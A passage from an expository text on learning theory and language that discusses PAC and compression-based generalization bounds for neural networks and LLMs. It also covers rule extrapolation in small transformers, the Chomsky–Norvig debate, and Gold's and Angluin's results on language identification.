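Suppose we have a sample on which every hypothesis in the class has an error rate within ε of its true error. The learner picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample. That hypothesis may look better than it is by up to ε, and the best one may look worse than it is by up to ε, so the learner loses at most 2ε by its choice. For a finite class, the sample is this representative with probability at least 1 − δ if

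*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With the same million hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 3,833 examples. Getting within 0.05 of the best hypothesis takes about 15,300, because that requires halving ε. These numbers are much larger than 370 because a single mistake no longer rules a hypothesis out. We have to compare error rates, and telling 10 per cent from 12 per cent takes a lot of data.

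PAC learning does not guarantee that the best hypothesis in the class is good. A larger class is more likely to contain a good hypothesis, but finding it takes more examples. The theory gives a formula for the number of examples needed, but it doesn't show whether the class contains a good hypothesis. Choosing a suitable class depends on what we already know about the subject.

### What "distribution-free" means

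PAC guarantees are called distribution-free because they hold for any distribution D, and the learner doesn't have to know anything about D. But the test examples must come from the same D as the training examples. If a learner trains on the toy distribution and we test it only on sentences of depth 3, the guarantee doesn't apply. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the shared distribution as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

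The guarantee also doesn't depend on how a hypothesis works inside. Error depends only on a hypothesis's answers, so a program that applies the two rules of the toy grammar counts as the same hypothesis as a huge lookup table with the same answers. The hypotheses in a small class don't have to be simple either. The bound is the same for a thousand very complicated hypotheses as for a thousand simple ones. We therefore can't infer from a low error how a hypothesis works or what it will do with sentences that are rare under D.

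### Networks that can fit anything

The hypothesis class of a modern neural network is so large that these formulas are no longer informative. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries, and replaced every training image's label with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn about the categories. They then trained standard image-recognition networks on these labels without changing the training settings.

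One of the networks, a version of the Inception design with 1,649,402 parameters, learned the random label of every training image. On test images it scored 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also got every training image right, but scored between 85.75 and 89.31 per cent on the test, depending on which standard precautions against overfitting were used. The lowest score came from training with none of them. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

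Counting hypotheses gives a useless bound here. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, ln|H| is about 36.6 million. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so the first formula guarantees only an error rate below about 730, and no error rate can exceed 1. VC dimension doesn't help either, because a class that can fit random labels on 50,000 images can presumably fit almost any labelling of them.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment counts against the idea that the small part of this enormous class that training reaches has a low capacity. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, they could not have fit the random labels and would have made mistakes on the training set. Instead, they fit the labels, and training accuracy was 90 percentage points higher than test accuracy. Any bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples must allow for that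 gap, even when the labels are the true ones.

The theorems are still correct. A finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution. A network can do well on the distributions found in practice without such a guarantee, but the classical bounds don't explain why it does.

### Counting bits

Step 3 of the derivation treats all hypotheses alike, but we can instead give each hypothesis *h* a weight P(*h*) before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. We then allow *h* a share δ × P(*h*) of the total risk of failure, and ln(1/P(*h*)) replaces ln|H| in the formula. David McAllester introduced bounds of this kind in the late 1990s, along with more sophisticated relatives called PAC-Bayes bounds. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that equal weights of 1/|H| give the textbook formula.

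A convenient way to choose the weights is by description length. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write down in a fixed code gets the weight 2^(−L), so ln(1/P(*h*)) is L × ln 2. A hypothesis with a 20-bit description needs the same 370 examples as before, even if the class also contains infinitely many longer ones. For a network, L is the size of the compressed file, so a network with millions of parameters can have a useful bound if it compresses well.

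Unlike the classical bounds, this one distinguishes true labels from random ones. It takes about 166,000 bits to write down 50,000 random choices among ten categories. A network that reproduces all of them almost certainly needs a description at least that long. The formula then gives an error bound of at least 2.3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the labels follow a pattern, a much shorter description may be enough.

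When a hypothesis makes some mistakes on its training data, the corresponding bound is

true error ≤ training error + Δ × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*)

where Δ is the range of possible values of the error, which is 1 for an ordinary error rate.

### Bounds for language models

Language models add further difficulties. They are very large, and the tokens in a text aren't independent of each other. The usual measure of error, called the loss, also has no maximum. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

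In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bound better than random guessing. They used whole documents as their independent examples. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, so that no token had a probability near zero. To make the models compressible, they trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random procedure turned into changes to the full set of weights. This worked for models with over 800 million parameters, but the compressed models with the best bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

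There are far more tokens than documents, so a bound that could use each token as an example would need much less compression. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derive such a bound in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* by comparing the model's loss on each token with the loss expected given the text so far. Each difference has an expected value of zero, however the tokens depend on each other, so the differences mostly cancel over a long text.

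They applied this to LLaMA2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, after rounding each weight to two bits. On a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound for the model with 7 billion parameters is 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for guessing at random. This is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of one in 19 instead of one in 32,000. The model's first choice of next token is wrong at most 47.5 per cent of the time.

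The bound for the model with 70 billion parameters is worse, at 6.39 bits and 58.3 per cent, although the larger model fits the text better. This is because, in the formula, two bits for each of 70 billion weights add about 20 percentage points to the bound on the error rate, compared with about six for 7 billion weights.

These numbers bound the model's average loss when the next token at each position in the training text is redrawn from the same source, with everything before it unchanged. They don't bound its loss on new contexts. If the training text contains "Ann says that Ben", the bound covers other ways that sentence could have continued, but not a sentence that starts differently. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model can't do well just by remembering the one it saw. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several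 sizes and found a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other tasks.

They also checked whether a simple table of word sequences would do equally well. Their best table predicts each token from the one before it and has a bound of 10.5 bits. Using the four previous tokens makes the table so large that its bound rises to 22.4 bits, which is worse than guessing. A small GPT-2 model has a bound of 7.9 bits with four tokens of context and 7.6 with 1,024. The bound therefore shows that the model has learned more than counts of neighbouring words, but the small improvement from the longer context gives little support to claims about long-distance structure.

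Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied how the bound changes as models grow, using models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They measured loss in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. Their bound adds several terms to the training loss. The largest is C × ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is the size of the compressed model, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens.

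In their illustration, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and uses three bits per parameter, which makes C about 1/9. The terms add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2. The guaranteed loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of one in 45, compared with one in 50,000 for random guessing. As the models grow, they lose less from rounding and their losses vary less from token to token, so the bound improves. But the largest term stays the same as long as each parameter takes a fixed number of bits.

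*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces that term by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A "student" network generates many candidate batches of training text, using a random-number generator that anyone can rerun. A "teacher" network, trained on real text, selects one batch. The student trains on it, and the code records only which batch it was. Anyone with the list of selections can repeat the process and rebuild the student. A selection takes very few bits to record when the student and teacher already make similar predictions.

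The resulting descriptions take about one bit per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, the largest term in the bound is then about 0.4 nats, compared with about 1.5 at four bits per parameter. The bound also gets tighter as models grow, because the number of bits per parameter falls. Qiu and colleagues calculate the description's length without producing the description, since searching through the candidates would take far too long, but the bound only requires that the description exists. The bound applies to the student and not to the teacher, so it isn't a guarantee for a model trained in the ordinary way.

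Other recent work extends the method beyond predicting text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained further on tasks with checkable answers, and compresses only the changes this training makes to the weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of models that grade other models' output. Its examples are independent and labelled, as in Valiant's definition.

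Researchers disagree about how much compression bounds explain. Lotfi and colleagues presented their first bound as mathematical proof that language models generalise beyond their training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only when some hypothesis with a short description fits the data, which is an assumption about the data, not a result of the theory. Once somebody has produced a model that is both compressed and accurate, we know that the assumption holds in that case, so the objection doesn't weaken the bound as a guarantee. But it does limit what the bound explains. A bound can show that a model with a short description will keep predicting text well, but not why human text is predictable by such a model.

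## Does success in one sense bring success in the other?

Suppose a learner of the toy language gets all 11,110 sentences up to depth 3 right and the infinitely many deeper ones wrong. Sentences of depth 4 or more have a total probability of 0.1^4, so the learner's error is 0.0001, a hundredth of what PAC learning allows when ε = 0.01.

Under any distribution, a learner can have a low error and still fail on all but a finite number of sentences. The probabilities of all the sentences add up to 1, so for any ε above zero, some finite list of sentences has a total probability of at least 1 − ε. A learner that handles only the sentences on that list has an error of at most ε. Making deep sentences more common only makes the list longer. If the probability of going one level deeper were 0.9 at every level instead of 0.1, a learner could fail on every sentence beyond depth 43 and still have an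 error below 0.01.

Adding test sentences helps only up to a point. We need about 30,000 random sentences for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the learner that fails beyond depth 3, and about 30 billion for one that fails beyond depth 9.

The same thing happens when the task is to predict the next word. An ideal model of the toy language has an average loss of 4.212 bits per sentence. A second model matches it up to the fourth name, but after the fifth and every later name it gives 99 per cent of its probability to "that", which the grammar never allows there. Its average loss is 4.213 bits. The loss would be infinite if the second model gave the correct words in deep sentences no probability, but one per cent is enough to keep the loss close to the ideal model's.

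### Same loss, different behaviour

Reizinger and colleagues produced this situation in small transformers trained on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as "aaabbb". Two rules define this language: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They then tested the transformers on prompts such as "abaa", which already break the second rule. No string in the language starts that way, so these prompts have probability zero under the training distribution. A model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's. Reizinger and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for following one rule when the prompt has already broken the other.

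The models did this in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues also gave two other groups of models extra training in completing impossible prompts. One group was trained on completions with unequal numbers of a's and b's, and the other on completions with equal numbers.

| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Completions with equal numbers | Range across runs |
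|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Extra practice with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Extra practice with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses are nearly the same because of how we calculate them. The usual measure of how far a model's distribution *q* is from the true distribution *p* is the KL divergence, which is the average extra loss from using *q* instead of *p*:

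KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over all strings *x*, and each term is multiplied by p(*x*). If no string in the language starts with "abaa", the model's predictions after "abaa" affect only terms where p(*x*) is zero. We can change those predictions however we like without changing the KL divergence. Even unlimited training data wouldn't determine them, because none of it would start with "abaa". Statisticians call such a property non-identifiable.

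Few strings of English words are strictly impossible, so Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for prompts that are merely rare. It concerns in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They start with a distribution that allows in-context learning and construct another that differs only at the end of long prompts of examples, where it makes the second-best answer slightly more probable than the best one. Such prompts become exponentially rarer as the number of examples grows. The KL divergence between the two distributions can therefore be as small as we like, although the second always gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on these prompts.

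The 43.7 per cent figure doesn't measure linguistic generalisation, because the grammar provides no correct way to continue "abaa". Somebody who knew the language perfectly might reasonably refuse to try. The comparison with chance is also uncertain. Reizinger and colleagues put chance at zero, based on untrained networks, but Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, calculate that picking symbols at random would succeed 15 per cent of the time. The experiment does establish that the loss doesn't determine this behaviour, so the networks' inductive bias must do so.

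That bias differs between network designs. Mészáros and colleagues trained five designs on six artificial languages. On the language of a's and b's, transformers extrapolated the rule in 66 per cent of cases. LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, did so in 38 per cent, with a similar loss. These figures are the highest values recorded in each run, so they aren't comparable with 43.7. On a language of b's followed by an even number of a's, LSTMs kept the number of a's even every time, while transformers did so only seven per cent of the time. The transformers were also bad at this on ordinary prompts, although their loss was almost as low as the LSTMs'.

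More recent experiments use test strings that have a correct answer under each competing rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, every string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. They were then tested on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested. One cluster of models accepted almost all of these strings, and another rejected most of them. A small third group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule would have failed on half of the incorrect training strings, so these models must have been doing something else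 on the earlier test.

Similar predictions don't imply similar internal representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are close in KL divergence but whose representations differ by more than a linear transformation.

### Knowing the grammar without the frequencies

Conversely, whether someone who has mastered the grammar will also do well statistically depends on the task. If the task is to name the person who is asleep, the grammar determines the answer, so the rule learner makes no errors under any distribution.

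Knowing the grammar isn't enough to predict the next word well. A speaker who knew the ten names and both rules of the toy grammar, but not how often people use each rule, would give "sleeps" and "says" a probability of one half each after a name. The speaker's average loss would be 4.80 bits per sentence, 0.59 bits above the ideal. The model that goes wrong after the fifth name is only 0.0007 bits above the ideal, a gap about 800 times smaller. Someone choosing between the two by loss would therefore pick the model with the wrong grammar.

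In English, the speaker would do much worse, because the words aren't equally common. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical. *Probabilistic grammars for natural languages* similarly objects that a purely formal grammar treats ordinary utterances and enormously long ones alike, whereas real speech has fairly sharp limits on complexity.

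Adding missing frequencies to a grammar is much easier than repairing a rule for rare sentences. In the toy language, the speaker only has to estimate how often "says" follows a name. After 1,000 sentences, the estimate will usually be within 0.02 of the true value of 0.1. But the same 1,000 sentences will probably include none with a depth greater than 3.

### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky's case for separating grammaticality from probability rested on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its ungrammatical reversal. He assumed that no part of either string had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule both out as equally "remote" from English. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, describe how people say the sentence with normal intonation and remember it after hearing it once or twice, but read the reversal out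 like a list and find it hard to remember.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that the argument depends on the unstated assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it hasn't seen. This is true of a model that copies the frequencies in its sample, but statisticians already knew how to avoid it. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, due to Alan Turing, for reserving some probability for unseen events.

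Pereira then calculated the probabilities with a very simple model. It predicts each word *y* from the previous word *x* alone, by way of a hidden class *c*:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x)

The sum runs over 16 classes, which the model forms by itself from newspaper text. Even if "green ideas" never occurs in that text, the model still gives it a reasonable probability when "green" tends to come before words of a class that includes "ideas". Using classes also leaves much less to learn. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all word pairs has 100 million entries, while this model needs about 320,000 numbers. Pereira's model makes Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse.

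Sprouse and colleagues accept that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings, and report a ratio of 38 when they use three-word sequences. But they don't accept the proposal by Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin that probability can replace grammar. They tested two of Lau and colleagues' models on examples from a syntax journal and a textbook. The models explained 13 to 31 per cent of the gradual variation in how acceptable people find sentences, which a yes-or-no grammar isn't meant to explain, but they missed 12 to 35 per cent of the contrasts that linguists had set up to isolate a grammatical property. Both models were far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date.

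A more lasting problem is that no cut-off in probability can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Suppose a model of the toy language gives the ungrammatical string "sleeps Ann" a probability of one in a billion. Each sentence of depth 4 has a probability of 0.9 in a billion, and deeper sentences are less probable, so "sleeps Ann" is more probable than all but 11,110 of the infinitely many sentences. Hu and colleagues point out that this happens whenever sentences have no maximum length and the model gives some ungrammatical string a non-zero probability.

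They relate probability to grammaticality by imagining that a speaker picks a message and then puts it into words, occasionally making an error. An ungrammatical string can be quite probable if it's a small slip in expressing a common message. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon. We should therefore compare what linguists call minimal pairs, which are sentences with nearly the same message, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge".

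Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on English sentences. In minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. When grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were paired at random, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75 per cent of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Comparing sentences with matching messages therefore helps, but not by much relative to the best corrected scores.

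Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people don't need a matching sentence to see that something is ungrammatical. A model may not need one either, if we examine its internal activity instead of its probabilities. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* describes a simple classifier that reads this activity. The researchers fitted the classifier to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that probability would mislead it. Across 25 models, its average accuracy on other sentences dropped by at most 3.2 percentage points. So the classifier picked up something other than probability, although the models had only learned to predict text.

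### Chomsky and Norvig

At a 2011 symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models. Chomsky answered that work on statistical models of language had adopted a notion of success new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

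Norvig agrees that engineering success isn't the goal of science, but considers it evidence that a model has got something right. He reran Pereira's calculation with an even cruder model, which had no word classes and used only books from 1800 to 1954, so the example could not have appeared in them. Chomsky's sentence was about 10,000 times more probable than its reverse under this model. Norvig also found that every pair of adjacent words in the sentence had in fact occurred before. For example, "ideas sleep" appears in "Ideas sleep in books", from a 1912 magazine.

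Another of Chomsky's examples concerns sentences like "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment". The verb has to agree with "she", however many times we repeat "ever". A model that looks back a fixed number of words will fail once there are enough repetitions. Norvig accepts this but says it only counts against models of that kind. A model that attaches probabilities to the rules of a grammar, as in the toy language, can connect words at any distance.

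Norvig thinks that grammaticality is a matter of degree. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but someone has written "It quaked her bowels". A yes-or-no grammar must either count this as a mistake or allow "quake" to take objects generally, while a probabilistic one can treat it as a rare use. If Norvig is right, handling an unseen sentence correctly is less well defined for English than for the toy language.

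One of Norvig's examples helps Chomsky's case. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. We can calculate the number of handshakes among *n* justices with a formula, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or look it up in a table that covers zero to nine justices. Norvig says that these are the same theory because they agree on every possible case, but that the formula would be more useful if Congress added a tenth justice. So a model can have low error on the cases that arise and still give no answer for the next one. Chomsky was right that accurate prediction can leave out the principle behind the data. But this doesn't show that statistical models can't learn the principle, and Norvig's objection to that stronger claim stands.

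### When low error forces the right rule

A low enough error sometimes guarantees that a learner has the right grammar. Suppose that a community accepts toy sentences up to depth 0, 1, 2 or 3, or has no limit, and that a learner has to work out which. The two most similar hypotheses, a limit at depth 3 and no limit, disagree only about sentences of depth 4 or more, which have a total probability of 0.0001. Every wrong hypothesis therefore has an error of at least 0.0001, so a learner with a lower error must have the right one.

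The general condition is that the class is finite and contains the right hypothesis, and any two hypotheses in it disagree on examples with a total probability of at least η (eta). Only the right hypothesis then has an error below η, so we can put η in place of ε in the PAC formula for a finite class. For the five hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this gives about 62,000 sentences, each labelled as accepted or not. With that many, the learner has at least a 99 per cent probability of being right at every depth, including depths that never occurred in its sample.

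We can reduce this number by changing the distribution. If sentences went one level deeper with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, η would be 0.0625 and 100 examples would be enough.

The guarantee disappears if we allow a limit at every depth. A limit at depth *k* and no limit disagree on sentences with a total probability of 0.1^(*k*+1), which approaches zero as *k* grows, so no η works for the whole class. Yet the class still has a VC dimension of 1, so it is as easy to learn in the PAC sense as before. A learner that has seen 1,000 sentences, all of them accepted, can be confident that its error is low. But if the limit were at depth 5, the learner would still have seen 1,000 accepted sentences 99.9 per cent of the time.

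A class can even lack a best hypothesis. Suppose the community has no limit, but the learner considers only grammars with a limit. Then every hypothesis is wrong, and for each one, another has a smaller error. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) constructs an infinite collection of languages with the same property, where the error can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

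When the sample fits several hypotheses, the learner's inductive bias decides between them. For example, after hearing only shallow sentences, a learner that prefers fewer rules will choose the toy grammar without a limit. But in a community that does have a limit, the same learner would be wrong until it encountered a sentence that the community rejected.

Mészáros and colleagues propose an ideal version of this preference, based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Each possible explanation of the data gets a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that implements it. In Solomonoff's original theory, the choice of weights eventually stops mattering because the data outweigh them. For a prompt with probability zero, no amount of training data can outweigh them, so the choice always matters. Nobody can compute K in general, so the proposal is a standard for comparison,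 not a practical method. Mészáros and colleagues also found informal evidence of a similar preference in a transformer, which first learned the simpler rule of putting a's before b's and only later learned to match their numbers.

However, which rule counts as simple depends on the learner. Li and colleagues varied weight decay, which penalises large weights and should discourage needless complexity. Weight decay pushed two-layer transformers towards checking the nesting of the brackets, but one-layer and three-layer transformers towards counting them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) adds that a learner needs more than a hypothesis class that contains the right rule. A model that works from its whole chain of reasoning has more information than one that looks at a single subproblem, but the paper argues that the extra information can make a wrong rule easier to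 describe than the intended one.

The training data can also affect whether a model that succeeds in one sense succeeds in the other. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned rules that give tokens different roles. When each token kept the same role throughout training, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed a test that reversed the roles, but models with a larger vocabulary succeeded. This is probably because memorising every token's role becomes harder as the vocabulary grows, while the rule stays the same.

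### When the test distribution changes

PAC guarantees assume that the test examples come from the training distribution, and it is easy to see why this matters. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, mentions image-recognition systems that have trouble with a horse on anything other than grass, because most horses in their training photographs were in pastures. Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues, including Pereira, published the standard bound for such cases in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010):

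test error ≤ training error + d + λ

Both errors here are averages over a whole distribution, not over a sample.

- *d* measures how much the change of distribution matters to the hypothesis class. For each pair of hypotheses, we compare how often they disagree under the training distribution and under the test distribution. The largest difference for any pair is *d*.
- λ (lambda) is the smallest total that any single hypothesis can achieve when we add its errors on the two distributions.

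The proof is short. Let *h* be the learner's hypothesis and *h\** the one that achieves λ.

1. Under the test distribution, the error of *h* is at most the error of *h\** plus the probability that the two disagree.
2. That probability is at most *d* higher than under the training distribution.
3. Under the training distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the probability is at most the sum of their errors there.

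Adding these up gives the bound.

We can apply the bound to the rule learner and the position learner, taking those two hypotheses as the whole class. The rule learner is never wrong, so λ is 0. Under the toy distribution, the two disagree with probability 0.0009. If the test distribution goes one level deeper with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, they disagree with probability 0.0072, so *d* is 0.0063. The bound for the position learner is 0.0072, which is exactly its error on the test distribution. Barman and colleagues describe experiments on numerical tasks in which small transformers also coped with slight shifts of this kind but got sharply worse as the test distribution moved further from the training distribution. They warn that a test too close to the training distribution can make a model seem to extrapolate when it is only robust to small changes.

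For a test with only sentences of depth 3, *d* rises to 0.8991. The bound for the position learner is then 0.9, which is again its true error. The bound for the rule learner is 0.8991, although that learner makes no mistakes. The two bounds are almost the same because *d* is defined for the whole class of hypotheses, not for the one each learner chose.

The problem gets worse with a class as large as a neural network's. If the test sentences are all deeper than anything in training, the class probably contains two hypotheses that agree on every training sentence and disagree on every test sentence. Then *d* is 1, and the bound puts no limit on the test error. We also can't estimate λ without correct answers for examples from the test distribution.

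Removing the position learner from the class would reduce *d* to 0 and guarantee success at every depth. But that would assume the learner doesn't go by position, which is what we wanted to find out.

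## Can a learner get from a finite sample to a whole language?

PAC learning allows a learner to be wrong about nearly every sentence of a language, as long as those sentences are rare. The standard E. Mark Gold had proposed in "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967) requires the learner to end up with exactly the right language. Gold's paper was a founding paper of learning theory and was largely about how children learn to speak.

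### Identification in the limit

In *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, Clark and Lappin (2010) explain identification in the limit. The target is one of a class of possible languages. The learner receives sentences of the target one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, it guesses a grammar. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many sentences, it guesses a correct grammar and never changes its guess again. It must do this for every language in the class and every permitted order. The learner is not told which strings are not sentences, and it doesn't have to know when its guess is correct.

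Take again the communities that accept toy sentences up to some depth *k* or have no limit. No learner can identify all their languages. To see why, imagine a teacher who wants the learner to fail:

1. The teacher repeats the ten sentences of depth 0 until the learner guesses a limit at depth 0. The learner must guess this eventually, because otherwise it would fail in a community where that is the limit.
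2. The teacher goes through all the sentences up to depth 1, again and again, until the learner guesses a limit at depth 1.
3. The teacher does the same for depth 2, depth 3 and so on, without end.

Every toy sentence eventually appears, so this is a permitted way to present the unlimited language. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

The problem arises only when the possible languages include both the unlimited one and infinitely many limited ones. Without the unlimited language, the learner could always guess that the limit is the greatest depth it has heard so far. If the unlimited language were included but the only possible limits were 0 to 3, the learner could guess the lowest limit that fits and switch to "no limit" on hearing anything deeper than 3.

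Gold's argument covers any class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. One such class is the regular languages, which are those that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can recognise. Another is the context-free languages, whose grammar rules each expand a single symbol, as the toy grammar's rules do.

A class of languages can meet Gold's standard without meeting Valiant's, or Valiant's without meeting Gold's. The toy class has a VC dimension of 1, so it is easy to learn in the PAC sense, but no learner can identify every language in it from sentences alone. A learner can identify any finite language by memorising the sentences it hears, but the class of all finite languages has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable.

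Gold also proved that identification becomes possible if somebody labels every string as a sentence or a non-sentence. The learner goes down a list of grammars and always guesses the first one that fits the data so far. Each wrong grammar ahead of the right one misclassifies some string, and the learner rejects that grammar when the string eventually appears with its label. Children don't get such labels. Clark's *Grammatical Inference and First Language Acquisition* describes the corrections some parents give as erratic, far from universal and apparently without effect.

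### Angluin's condition

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages a learner can identify from sentences alone. Each language L in the class must have a finite set of sentences T such that no language in the class contains all of T and is a proper subset of L. There must also be a procedure for listing T. Without such a set, a learner might guess a language that is too large, and further sentences would never contradict the guess. Once the learner has heard all of T, it can guess L and rule out any smaller language inside it.

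In the toy class, a single sentence of depth 3 can serve as T for the language with a limit at depth 3, because every language in the class that contains that sentence also contains all shallower sentences. The unlimited language has no such set, since any finite set of its sentences has a greatest depth, *k*, and the language with a limit at *k* contains the whole set.

Some infinite classes satisfy the condition and are also quick to learn. Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud showed this in 2007 for the substitutable context-free languages. A language is substitutable if any two strings that can fill the same gap in one sentence can fill the same gaps in every sentence. The toy language has this property, and a learner that relies on it needs only eleven sentences: the ten of depth 0 and "Ann says that Ben sleeps". All the names occur before "sleeps", so the learner treats them as interchangeable.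 Both "sleeps" and "says that Ben sleeps" occur after "Ann", so it treats these as interchangeable too. Replacing "sleeps" with "says that Ben sleeps" in the longest sentence gives "Ann says that Ben says that Ben sleeps", and the learner can repeat this replacement any number of times.

This learner generalises from depth 1 to every depth because it cannot learn that the limit is at depth 1. In a community with that limit, it would hear the same eleven sentences and draw the wrong conclusion, and no further sentence would correct it. Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, argues that this inability is a general consequence of generalising from a few examples to an infinite pattern, and that people have it too. People who are told that two birds are "warbler-barblers" never consider that these might be the only two there will ever be.

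English isn't substitutable, because two strings that share one context don't always share the others. "Asleep" and "a doctor" can both follow "Ann is", but only "a doctor" can come before "called". Clark and Lappin accept that full interchangeability is rare in natural languages, and describe later work by Clark in which strings need to share only some of their contexts.

### Which standard suits a child?

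Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children are born with knowledge specific to language. Children hear sentences but get little information about non-sentences, and Gold proved that this isn't enough to identify a language from a broad class. Something must therefore restrict the grammars that children consider. The argument is a mathematical version of the "poverty of the stimulus" argument.

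Clark and Lappin object to several of Gold's assumptions. Human languages need not form a class that contains every finite language. Parents don't choose sentences to make their children fail. Children don't end up with exactly the same grammar as their parents, or languages would never change. In other respects, Gold's standard is too lenient, since it allows unlimited time and data.

If sentences arrive at random, a learner can draw conclusions from the kinds that never occur. Suppose a child knows the toy distribution and has heard 50,000 sentences, none deeper than 3. If there were no limit on depth, about five of them should have been deeper, and the chance of hearing none would be 0.7 per cent. The child can therefore be fairly sure, without being told, that the community has a limit at depth 3.

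Clark chooses a variant of PAC learning as the standard that best fits what we know about children. The learner gets only valid sentences, drawn at random. It must succeed with high probability but not with certainty, since a small proportion of children never acquire language. It has to get close to the target but need not match it exactly, because adults with nearly identical backgrounds disagree about sentences such as "Each of the boys didn't come". It has to cope only with distributions that a probabilistic version of the grammar could produce, as in the toy language.

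Heinz thinks that this last restriction does most of the work, and that writers who credit statistics with defeating Gold's theorem have overlooked it. He compares results on what a learner can achieve from valid sentences under different assumptions:

| How the sentences arrive | What is learnable in principle |
|---|---|
| In any order | No class with all finite languages and an infinite one |
| At random, from any distribution | The same |
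| In an order that some program produces | The same |
| In an order that a "primitive recursive" program produces | Every language whose sentences a program can list |
| At random, from a distribution that a program can calculate | Every such distribution |

Making the data random doesn't help if the learner has to cope with every distribution, as Angluin showed in 1988. In the toy example, a community might have no depth limit but go beyond depth 3 so rarely that 50,000 sentences usually include no such case. Restricting the order of the data can help, even without probabilities. Gold's teacher has to wait for the learner's next guess, however long that takes. An unrestricted program can do this by simulating the learner, but a primitive recursive program in general cannot, because it is, roughly, one in which every loop has a limit set before it starts.

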